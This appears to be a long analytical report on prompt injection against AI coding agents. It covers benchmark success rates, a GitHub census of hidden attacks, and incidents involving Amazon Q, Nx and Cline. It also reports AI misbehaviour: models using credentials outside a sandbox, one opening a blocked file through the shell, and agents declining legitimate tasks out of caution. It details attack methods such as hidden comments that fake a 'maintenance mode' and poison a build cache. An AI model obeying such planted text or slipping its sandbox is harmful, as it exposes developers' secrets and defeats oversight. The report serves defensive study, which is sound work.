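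Maintainers also need to retest a workflow after changing the agent or its settings, since an update can alter what the harness allows. *GitInject* (2026) is an open-source tool for this that creates temporary repositories and runs real GitHub workflows in them, whereas earlier security tests only simulated the agent's tool calls.

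## How often do the attacks succeed in tests?

Demonstrations such as Guan's and PromptArmor's show that an attack can work, but not how often. To measure that, researchers run an agent against many prepared attacks and calculate the attack success rate, the share in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Each study sets its own rule for what counts as success, so a rate of 50 per cent may refer to stolen data in one paper and a harmless command in another.

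### The first large test

In September 2025, Liu and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic test of coding agents, using a framework called AIShellJack. The models tested date from mid-2025, so the success rates are out of date, but the method still shows how such rates are measured.

The researchers wrote 314 planted instructions using actions from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that companies use to check whether their security software detects attacks. The actions included listing environment variables, finding private keys and creating a user account. Most instructions described an action in neutral words and left the agent to work out the command. The researchers removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration", which a real attacker would avoid and which might have triggered the models' safety training.

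The researchers put each instruction into a file of coding rules, loaded it alongside a real open-source project, and asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules. In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses a model for the user, the attacks succeeded in 67 to 84 per cent of tests, depending on the project. They succeeded less often in GitHub Copilot. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was above 70 per cent in Cursor but 41 per cent in Copilot, on the same project and with the same instructions.

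Averaged over five projects, Cursor's automatic mode carried out 91.1 per cent of the instructions to explore the system, 68.2 per cent of those to obtain credentials and 55.6 per cent of those to send data out. The last figure comes from only nine instructions, or 45 tests. To steal credentials, an attacker must both obtain them and send them out. The researchers mostly tested these steps separately, so neither figure measures how often a complete theft succeeds.

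Several test conditions affected the results. Both editors had auto-approve on and no list of forbidden commands. The researchers ran each test once and stopped it after 180 seconds. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched even part of the expected one, whether or not the command achieved anything. Two of them checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that 89.6 per cent of the successes had run in full. If that share also holds for the highest success rate, 84 per cent, then about 75 per cent of those attacks ran in full.

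Auto-approve mattered less than one might expect, because an agent following injected instructions can also write harmful code for the developer to run later. In 88 per cent of a further 314 tests of this method, the agent wrote at least part of the harmful code.

The wording of the attack mattered far more. The researchers varied the text around 20 of the instructions. The full version had a heading that made the action compulsory and a sentence giving a reason for it.

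| Text around the instruction | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Heading and reason | 15 |
| Heading only | 17 |
| Reason only | 0 |
| Almost nothing | 1 |
| Heading and reason, elsewhere in the file | 19 |

Changing the developer's request made little difference, with 15 to 19 successes for every version. The results come from one editor and a small sample, but a drop from 17 to 0 is too large to be due to chance. Anyone who tested Cursor with only the weaker wording would have concluded that it was nearly immune.

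### The same attack during different tasks

In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues kept the attack nearly constant and varied what the developer asked for. Their test, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), consists of 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 in 20 real open-source projects that the researchers had poisoned.

The researchers planted harmful code, not text addressed to the model. They put it in a build file when the task was to install the project, and in a test file for the other tasks. If the code ran, it sent a list of the computer's user accounts to a server the researchers controlled, and they counted the attack as a success only if the list arrived. The list contained no passwords, but code that can send this list can usually send other files too.

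| What the developer asked for | Data reached the attacker | Agent warned the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

In the part of the experiment without added skills or rules, Codex read the poisoned file less often when running tests (72 per cent of runs) than when installing software (86 per cent). Once it had read the file, however, the data escaped 51 per cent of the time during testing and 26 per cent during installation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the task changes how the agent interprets what it reads. In one project, an agent installing the software noticed a suspicious command in the build file and warned the developer before running it. When asked to run the same project's tests, it treated the poisoned file as part of the test setup and kept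 fixing and rerunning it.

Codex's low rate for bug fixes is probably due to it running fewer of the tests rather than being more careful, since it almost never warned anyone. Running fewer tests also seems to explain why very short requests reduced the overall rate from 25.8 to 20.5 per cent. In a keyboard software project, a normal request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, which reached the harmful code, while a terse one led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, which did not. The read rates barely changed, which doesn't support the researchers' contrary suggestion elsewhere in the paper that a vague request makes the agent explore more and so discover the poisoned file.

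CIPR therefore measures whether an agent inspects a stranger's code before running it, not whether it ignores a stranger's instructions.

### Planted text in pages, files and messages

Two other tests from 2026 are closer to indirect prompt injection. The newer one, RedClaw-Bench, appeared in October. To create its 330 cases, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, used a language model to invent the user's tasks, write the hostile text and build the files and web pages. Thirty of the cases are ordinary injections, in which the agent reads the hostile text during a task and the attack has to steer it within the same session.

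| | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| User's task completed | 70.0% | 36.7% |

Seven of the 30 attacks succeeded against Codex and five against Claude Code. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 12 to 41 per cent for Codex and from 7 to 34 per cent for Claude Code, so the test can't show which agent resists better. The rates also cover attacks that aim to delete files or weaken security settings rather than steal credentials, and some of the tasks are office work such as filing invoices.

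Most of the other cases concern files that an agent loads again in later sessions. In some, hostile text was meant to make the agent copy the attacker's instructions into its own instruction file or install a malicious skill. This worked in 65.0 per cent of cases with Codex and 26.7 per cent with Claude Code. In others, the instructions were already in place when the session began, and Codex carried out the attacker's aim in 65.0 per cent of cases and Claude Code in 21.7 per cent. Both kinds of attack succeeded much more often against Codex than ordinary injections did. Saving a line to a settings file may look harmless, and agents are supposed to follow their instruction files. Li and colleagues tested planting and later use on separate cases, so the two rates can't be multiplied to give the chance of a complete attack.

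*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) tested a different product, OpenClaw, on a live machine. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant that can run shell commands, and for the test it had working email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The test ran 169 attacks against it with each of five models. Overall, the attacks succeeded least often with Claude Opus 4.6 (10.7 per cent) and most often with Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6 per cent). Success rates varied more with the channel used to deliver the attack than with the model.

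| Where the attack arrived | Attacks per model | Success rate across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% for every model |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% to 100% |
| Documents on the machine | 50 | 0% to 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% to 20% |
| Public pages on GitHub's Gist service | 50 | 0% to 20% |

The group-chat result was largely due to the harness. OpenClaw gave messages from other group members the same role label as its owner's messages, so even a model that respected the labels perfectly would have had reason to obey them. Tool output had its own label. Four of the five models ignored every hostile Gist page, the channel most like the web page in the schematic example. Repository links matter most to programmers, but only four attacks used them, which is too few to give a reliable rate.

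Zhao and colleagues did not repeat their runs or calculate confidence intervals. They used a language model to judge the results, but also checked for concrete effects such as sent emails and changed security settings. The overall rates depend heavily on how many attacks they wrote for each channel. Weighting each row of the table equally would raise the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 10.7 to about 30 per cent.

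### Why the rates can't be ranked across studies

Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 at most 1 per cent of the time in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two earlier tests of agents that call simulated tools. The rate was 64.7 per cent when Li and colleagues ran the model in OpenClaw on their test cases about planting instructions. An attack success rate depends on the model, harness, permissions and attacks, so neither figure describes the model alone. The four studies differ in nearly all of these factors.

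| Study | What the researchers planted | What the agent could do without asking | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Instructions in a rule file | Run any command | Running at least part of the expected command |
| Zhu and colleagues | Harmful code in build and test files | Run any command | Data arriving at the attacker's server |
| Li and colleagues | Text in emails, files, web pages and the agent's own settings | Whatever the harness allows by default | The change the attacker wanted, such as a deleted file |
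| Zhao and colleagues | Chat messages, emails, documents, web pages and repositories | Whatever the live installation allowed | The attacker's goal, as judged by a model and checked against records |

An agent's permissions alone could completely change a test result. In CIPR, Codex could contact any server. Under Codex's Auto preset, with network access off, the harmful code might still have run but could not have sent the data out directly. The 45.5 per cent figure is a fair warning to developers who remove the restrictions, but it doesn't measure the risk for those who keep them.

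Success rates also vary with the harness when the model and the attacks stay the same. With GPT-5.4 and no added skills or rules, Zhu and colleagues recorded a success rate of 22.6 per cent in Codex and 7.7 per cent in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. On their planting cases, Li and colleagues recorded 64.7 per cent for the same model in OpenClaw and 9.3 per cent in SeClaw, an agent designed for security.

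#### Refusing the attack and failing the task

SeClaw had a low attack success rate, but with GPT-5.4 it completed only 39.3 per cent of the users' tasks in those cases, against 76.0 per cent for OpenClaw. An agent that refused every request or crashed at the start would have an attack success rate of zero and be useless. A low rate therefore means little without the share of tasks the agent completed, which researchers call its utility.

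On RedClaw-Bench, attacks on Claude Code succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time, but its utility was only 36.7 per cent, about half that of Codex. Some of the attacks may have failed because the agent stopped before it reached the hostile text or could act on it. In CIPR, attacks on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 6.6 per cent of the time, but the results list no completed tasks in 610 usable runs, and another 53 runs failed for technical reasons. Claude Code is widely used, so its failure to complete any tasks suggests a fault in the test set-up.

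A better measure is the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and the attacker got nothing. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues report a share of 34.9 per cent when it ran tests and 50.0 per cent when it installed a project. But they also give two different completion rates for Codex under the same settings, 64.3 and 36.8 per cent, so their utility figures may be unreliable.

#### Fixed attacks and persistent attackers

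All four studies used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the agent's behaviour. A real attacker can see one attack fail and write another, as Forever Security's researchers did when Claude Code proved harder to fool than Codex. The wording experiment in AIShellJack shows how much rewording can improve an attack. A low success rate for fixed attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed with time and a copy of the agent to practise on.

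The choice of attacks can also raise the success rate. Li and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already worked in a trial, normally against OpenClaw running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 attempts, about 20 per cent of the planting attacks had qualified. Selecting attacks this way makes sense for a test meant to reveal weaknesses, but the resulting rates are higher than they would be for hostile text in general.

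The selection also happens to show how much results vary from one run to the next. Nearly all the planting attacks had presumably succeeded against OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro during selection, but 81.3 per cent succeeded when the researchers ran the finished benchmark on the same pairing, so almost one in five worked the first time and failed the second. Such variation largely averages out over CIPR's 1,920 runs but could easily reverse the order of two agents tested on 30 cases.

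Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, since the attacks and scoring stay the same. In CIPR, switching Codex from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 barely changed the overall attack success rate, which was 23.0 per cent with GPT-5.5. That model, released in April 2026, is the newest in the four studies. Newer models are already in use, and their rates may be quite different.

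### From one hostile text to many

A rate of 1 per cent sounds safe, but an agent may meet more than one hostile text. Suppose that it obeys each with probability *p* and meets *n* of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it ignores them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it obeys at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 200, the chance that the agent obeys at least one text is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The chance passes one half at the 69th text. If *p* were a tenth as large, at 0.001, the chance over 200 texts would still be 18 per cent.

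Independence means that knowing the outcome for one text doesn't help predict the outcome for the next, and this is often false. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 10.7 per cent of the attacks in LivePI overall. For 50 attacks at that rate, the formula gives a probability above 99 per cent of at least one success. But the model ignored the attacks in all 50 Gist pages and obeyed those in all 15 group messages. Because the successes clustered by channel, the average over all channels was a poor forecast for any one of them.

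The assumption also fails when an attacker reuses a single attack. Suppose 1 per cent of attack designs always work against a model and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one design at random and posts 200 copies has a 1 per cent chance of success, because the copies all work or all fail. If the attacker instead picks each of the 200 designs separately at random, the chance that at least one works is again 87 per cent.

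The expected number of successes is two in both cases (200 × 0.01). The difference between them matters when the 200 copies reach 200 different developers. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker will probably get a few victims. If everyone uses the same model and it always responds the same way, the attacker will usually get none and occasionally get all 200. Real models fall between these cases because their responses are partly random and each developer's task and settings differ.

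The danger can also be greater than the formula predicts when attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure raises *p* with every attempt. Learning this way is easiest in a public build pipeline. But a developer who notices the first attempt can block the source of the rest.

Finally, *n* counts only hostile texts, and nearly everything a coding agent reads is harmless. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, an agent would read about two million pages to encounter 200 hostile ones. Laboratory tests can estimate *p* for a particular set of attacks, but *n* depends on how much hostile text attackers have put where agents will read it.

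## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers do plant instructions for coding agents in real projects, but hidden instructions are rare on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 19 of them tried to steal secrets. The READMEs of two million popular repositories contained four more attacks, none of which tried to steal secrets.

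These figures count attempts, not thefts. In August 2025, ordinary malware in the Nx packages stole thousands of credentials from developers and used the victims' own AI coding agents to help search for them. The closest known case to a theft through prompt injection is the Cline project's loss of a publishing token in early 2026, but the evidence that the attacker used injection is circumstantial.

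### How the census worked

About 95 million of the items came from a complete crawl of the public issues and pull requests created on GitHub from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site, which extended the search back to August 2025 and added comments.

Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text of any kind, because searching for suspicious phrases mostly finds people discussing prompt injection. When they searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 such phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates they checked were false alarms. After finding hidden text, they narrowed it down in stages.

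| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, leaving out routine markers from automated tools | 4,902,477 |
| A fast AI model flagged the text as a possible injection | 34,448 |
| A stronger model kept it | 13,141 |
| The text did not come entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Human reviewers confirmed that it was addressed to AI | 2,281 |

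Without human review, the census would have reported more than 20 times as many attacks. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items the model had put in a milder category.

Two thirds of the 2,281 findings were projects' messages to their own agents. In one project, an agent posts a hidden note to claim an issue so that other agents leave it alone. Another 374 influenced what an agent wrote, often by setting the language of its code reviews, and 345 were restrictions on what agents could do or requests that they identify themselves. The rate of hidden text addressed to AI more than doubled between June and September, but the number of attacks showed no clear trend.

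The harmless messages could still help attackers later. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers recording that someone had approved a change or skipped a check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, and an agent that doesn't check who wrote it might accept it. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real markers.

### What the attackers wanted

Nakibly and Babo counted a text as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests. Besides the 19 attempts to steal secrets, they found 16 attempts to use the agent for a side job and eight to falsify its decision about an issue or pull request. Eleven of the 16 were copies of a single account's request that any agent working on its repositories star them and follow the account. Counting that request once leaves 33 attacks.

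The most elaborate attempt at theft was an issue posted in July 2026 to the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. The visible text was an ordinary report that the program crashed when an API key contained special characters. The project uses an agent to check issues for duplicates, and in a hidden comment the attacker told this agent that it was in a special maintenance mode. The attacker then instructed it to use its shell to copy the job's GitHub token, in encoded form, into a variable whose name resembled the agent's normal output. If a later step in the job had printed or posted that variable, the attacker could have read the token.

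The attacker had evidently studied the project, because the comment named the agent's actual shell tool. Nine of the 43 attacks included such details, which appear in a project's workflow files. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent the project ran, usually the one that sorts new issues.

Some of the people who posted these attacks may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and the typical account was almost three years old at the time of the post. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 harmless posts that were clearly tests, but kept these six because a criminal could use the same services to collect real secrets.

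The hidden text of 34 of the 43 attacks was still online and intact when Nakibly and Babo checked in November 2026, long after the attackers had posted it. Some of it was in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the attack.

The four README attacks used two texts, each found in two copies of a repository. One told AI systems to buy a certain digital token. The other told coding agents to carry out a long installation and training process without asking the user for confirmation. Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 newly created repositories, in case attackers preferred obscure ones, and found no attacks in their READMEs.

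### Would the attacks have worked?

To find out, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack targeted, such as one that sorts issues. The tools were simulated, so the researchers could record the commands each model requested without running them.

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed any of the hidden instructions. It did so in eight of the 43 attacks, or 19 per cent.

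| Attacker's aim | Attacks | Obeyed by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 19 | 4 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | 0 |
| Falsify the agent's decision | 8 | 4 |

Requests to falsify a decision may have worked better because they were close to the agent's normal job. An agent that sorts issues routinely applies labels, so applying the attacker's label looks less suspicious than printing a token. The numbers are too small to confirm this. The result still matters for public projects, because a small, cheap model is a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue.

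The other four models obeyed none of the 43 attacks. But if the outcomes were independent, a model that obeyed 7 per cent of such attacks would still have about a 4 per cent chance of ignoring all 43. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so on those it avoided the attack but also left the legitimate task undone.

When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model obeyed any of the attacks. This is almost true by definition, because the hidden instructions were in the comments and the researchers counted an action as obedience only if the same model did not take it without them. The test therefore supports removing comments as a defence only against attacks hidden in HTML comments.

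The replay also gave each model only one response. A real agent would continue after its first tool call, which could give a multi-step attack more chances to succeed or the model more chances to notice it. The researchers wrote their own short instructions for the agents, but a project's actual instructions and harness could make the attacks easier or harder.

### What the census could not see

The census covered only hidden text on public GitHub pages. It would have missed the pull request title that Guan used against Claude Code Security Review, because titles are visible. It also did not cover instruction files, source code or the services that agents reach through MCP. Its coverage of comments was limited because by August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2 per cent as many issues as the crawl.

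Nakibly and Babo cite a separate survey of 1.2 billion addresses across the wider web that found about 13 injections per million pages. GitHub's rate for all hidden text addressed to AI was similar, at 16 per million items. Much of this text on the web, as on GitHub, serves purposes other than attack, such as keeping AI systems from using a site's content. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a coding agent reading documentation would meet an attempt to steal credentials.

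### Why the average misleads

The census and the replay together give a rough estimate of the danger from an average item on GitHub. Suppose that an agent reads a million items, that one in 3.3 million contains an attack, and that the agent obeys 19 per cent of attacks, as GPT-5.6 Luna did. The expected number of successful attacks is

1,000,000 × (1 / 3,300,000) × 0.19 ≈ 0.06

An agent's maintainers should expect about one successful attack for every 17 million such items it reads. The estimated success rate for attacks that seek secrets is about half as high, because these made up four of the eight attacks that Luna obeyed.

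This calculation assumes that attacks are spread at random, but attackers choose their targets. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search software company Elastic. In 11 of those 19, the attacker sought secrets. These companies were among the first to let AI agents handle issues publicly, and several of them pay rewards for reports of security flaws.

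Gemini CLI's repository alone received four attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the first attack was number 21,573 and the last was 28,901. That range contains at most about 7,300 items, or roughly one attack per 1,800 items. This exaggerates the rate because the range starts and ends with an attack. But counting every number up to 28,901 still gives one attack per 7,200 or so, more than 450 times the GitHub average.

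If an agent obeyed 19 per cent of attacks, four attacks would produce about 0.8 expected successes. Applying the GitHub average to the same 7,300 items gives about 0.0004. This gap is why the maintainers of a prominent project can't rely on the average. The 0.8 figure is not an estimate of what happened at Google, because the replay included none of Google's models, and none of the five models it tested obeyed the issue that asked for the GitHub token.

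For most other projects, the average probably overstates the risk from hidden text. Many have no agent that reads outsiders' issues, so an attack posted in an issue can't succeed until someone points an agent at it. But little-known projects have been attacked too. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed in November, 12 had fewer than ten stars.

### Amazon Q: a prompt that never ran

In July 2025 an attacker put harmful instructions into a release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, rather than into something the assistant would read. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system had a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the public repository, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included that code.

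AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes the addition as a prompt that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Its purpose was destruction, not theft. AWS found that the code changed nothing in customers' environments because a syntax error had stopped it from running.

SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* reports that the extension had more than 964,000 total installations, which is not the number of people who received the faulty version. The attacker delivered the prompt by misusing an overly powerful token and did not need to deceive a model. If the prompt had worked, the assistant would have done the damage.

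### Nx: malware that used AI tools

An attack on Nx, a tool for building software projects, led to theft. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of several Nx packages on npm, where the packages remained for four hours.

Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* is the project's own account of how this happened. An automated job checked the titles of new pull requests and copied each title into a shell command. The attackers put their own commands in a title, and the shell ran them with the project's permissions. The commands obtained a GitHub token, which the attackers used to start the publishing job with an altered script that stole the npm publishing token.

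Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review also began with a pull request title, but in that case a model read the title and followed the instructions in it. At Nx, the shell ran the title directly, with no AI involved. The Nx flaw is closer to SQL injection and has a similarly dependable fix.

The altered packages contained a script that ran on a developer's computer during installation. It searched for sensitive data, tried to use any AI tools it found there, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* says the script looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q as a new way of finding secrets. According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, thousands of developers had data stolen, including npm and GitHub tokens, SSH keys, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

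Ordinary malware caused these losses. It was already running with the developer's permissions, so it could prompt the AI tools directly, much as a user would. An AI tool could presumably save the attackers from listing every place a secret might be, but the script could also search without one. Strumpflohner does not say how much of the stolen data the AI tools found. Resistance to injection would not have prevented the theft, but a model that refused a suspicious request from its apparent user might have made the search less effective.

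### Cline: a stolen publishing token

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an automated job in which Claude read new issues and had access to a shell. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue. Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and described it in *Clinejection* on his website (adnanthekhan).

The job copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in the title. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The job held an Anthropic API key but no publishing tokens, and its GitHub token could not change the code.

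An attacker could still reach the publishing tokens through the cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. The job that read issues shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Code running in the first job could replace files in the cache, and the publishing job would later load them and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens. The tokens for nightly versions could also publish normal releases.

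Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and received no substantive reply, so he published it on 9 February. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that the maintainers removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing the tokens. But they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. This version also installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose assistant that Zhao and colleagues tested. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Rizwan says that the rest of the package was unchanged and that nobody accessed user data. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware instead.

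Several facts suggest that the thief used Khan's route. Between 31 January and 3 February, before Khan had published his findings, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised signs of a cache-tampering tool he had released. On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and the unauthorised release a week later showed that at least the npm token had still been valid.

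None of this establishes how the attacker got into the cache. Khan calls the job that read issues the most obvious path but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used prompt injection but does not identify an issue that did so. Someone clearly used a stolen publishing token, and prompt injection is the most likely explanation for how they got it.

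### Later cases on live systems

Other cases have come close to criminal theft, but none has been confirmed as one. Meged took secrets from Anthropic's live pipeline as a researcher, Tenet Security used only a harmless test package, and monitoring software stopped the agent on a Forever Security customer's computer.

Criminals have also tried prompt injection on other kinds of AI system. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports such attempts against honeypots, decoy servers that researchers use to observe attackers. The honeypots imitated services for running AI applications, so these attempts don't show how often criminals target developers' coding agents.

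A successful theft might also go unrecognised. When somebody misuses a stolen token, the victim has little reason to connect it with a web page or issue that an agent read weeks earlier. Meged told Help Net Security that his last method of taking secrets from Anthropic's pipeline left no logs and made no connection to an attacker's server. Cline learned that an outsider still had its token because somebody used it to publish a package under Cline's name. A thief who used such a token only to read private code would be much harder to notice.

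## Can the model be made to ignore injected instructions?

Newer models ignore far more injected instructions than older ones, but no developer has produced a model that ignores them all. Training probably accounts for most of the improvement, because attacks have also succeeded less often in tests with other safeguards switched off. Filters that screen what the model reads can lower the success rate further. Written rules telling an agent to be careful have been less effective.

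### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed training a model to rank instructions by their source. Instructions from the company that built the application came first, then the user's, and text from tools and websites came last. The role labels in the prompt already recorded the source, but the model had to learn which instruction to follow when two conflicted.

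The researchers trained the model to comply with a user's request if it was compatible with higher-ranked instructions. If the two conflicted, the model learned to answer as though the lower-ranked instruction were absent. The researchers used a simpler rule for web pages and tool output, training the model to ignore every instruction there. After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more attacks, including some types that were not in the training examples, but it also refused some harmless requests.

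A coding agent cannot ignore every instruction in tool output, because it has to follow installation notes and project conventions. Ignoring all such instructions may suit an assistant that summarises web pages.

### Training against simulated attackers

Developers also use adversarial training, in which an opponent, often another model, plants instructions in the web pages, files and messages of a simulated task. The model in training earns a reward for finishing the user's task and loses it for obeying the planted text. The opponent then searches for wording that still works, and developers train the model on the attacks that succeed.

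The model can learn only from the attacks that the opponent finds, so an attacker with a new approach could still succeed. If Ye and colleagues are right that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar types of attack, this training makes more types familiar but doesn't teach the model to identify where a text came from.

Training can also make a model so cautious that it ignores genuine setup notes or abandons a harmless task. In the replay of real GitHub attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to about half the items, although a separate safeguard may have caused this.

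### What the developers report

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's cards include results from a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark covers several kinds of agent, including those that operate a computer through its screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the results from July 2026.

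| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's results barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so resistance doesn't necessarily improve with each new model. Anthropic published the comparison, and its training may have prepared its models for this kind of test better than its rivals' training did.

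The table includes no Google model. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time against models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those models have since been replaced, and success rates from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic has reported further progress since July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

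The same card warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists the handling of pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that differ from Opus 5. Pasted text is difficult for any model that ranks instructions by source. If a developer copies an error log into the chat, the log has the same label as the developer's own request, even if an attacker wrote part of it.

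Cheaper models have improved too. In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in coding and computer-use tests against adaptive attackers, who change their approach after a failure. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of attacks on agents operating a graphical interface.

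#### Coding compared with using a screen

The difference in attack success between coding and screen use was already large in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. An agent that writes code but also controls a browser, like the one in Antigravity, may therefore be easier to attack than its coding results suggest.

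The zero was a large improvement on Opus 4.5. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reports that 0.7 per cent of single attempts succeeded in coding tests of that model, and that the rate rose to 17.5 per cent with 200 attempts. Letting the model reason at length before acting reduced those rates to 0.3 and 10.0 per cent.

Later tests did find successful attacks on coding agents. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives success rates for adaptive attackers of 0.41 per cent for the new model and 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher rate, so the attacks may have improved. The risk also depends on whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41 per cent of attempts succeeded, an attacker with 200 attempts would expect about 0.8 successes per scenario,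 which is much worse than breaking 0.41 per cent of the scenarios.

For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

#### Taking credentials without an attacker

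A model may also look for secrets on its own, as Gemini did when it used the shell to open a file that Antigravity had blocked. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

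A model that stays within such limits would presumably give less help to an attacker who wants a protected file, but the test included no planted instructions, so it doesn't measure resistance to injection. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

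### Screening what the model reads

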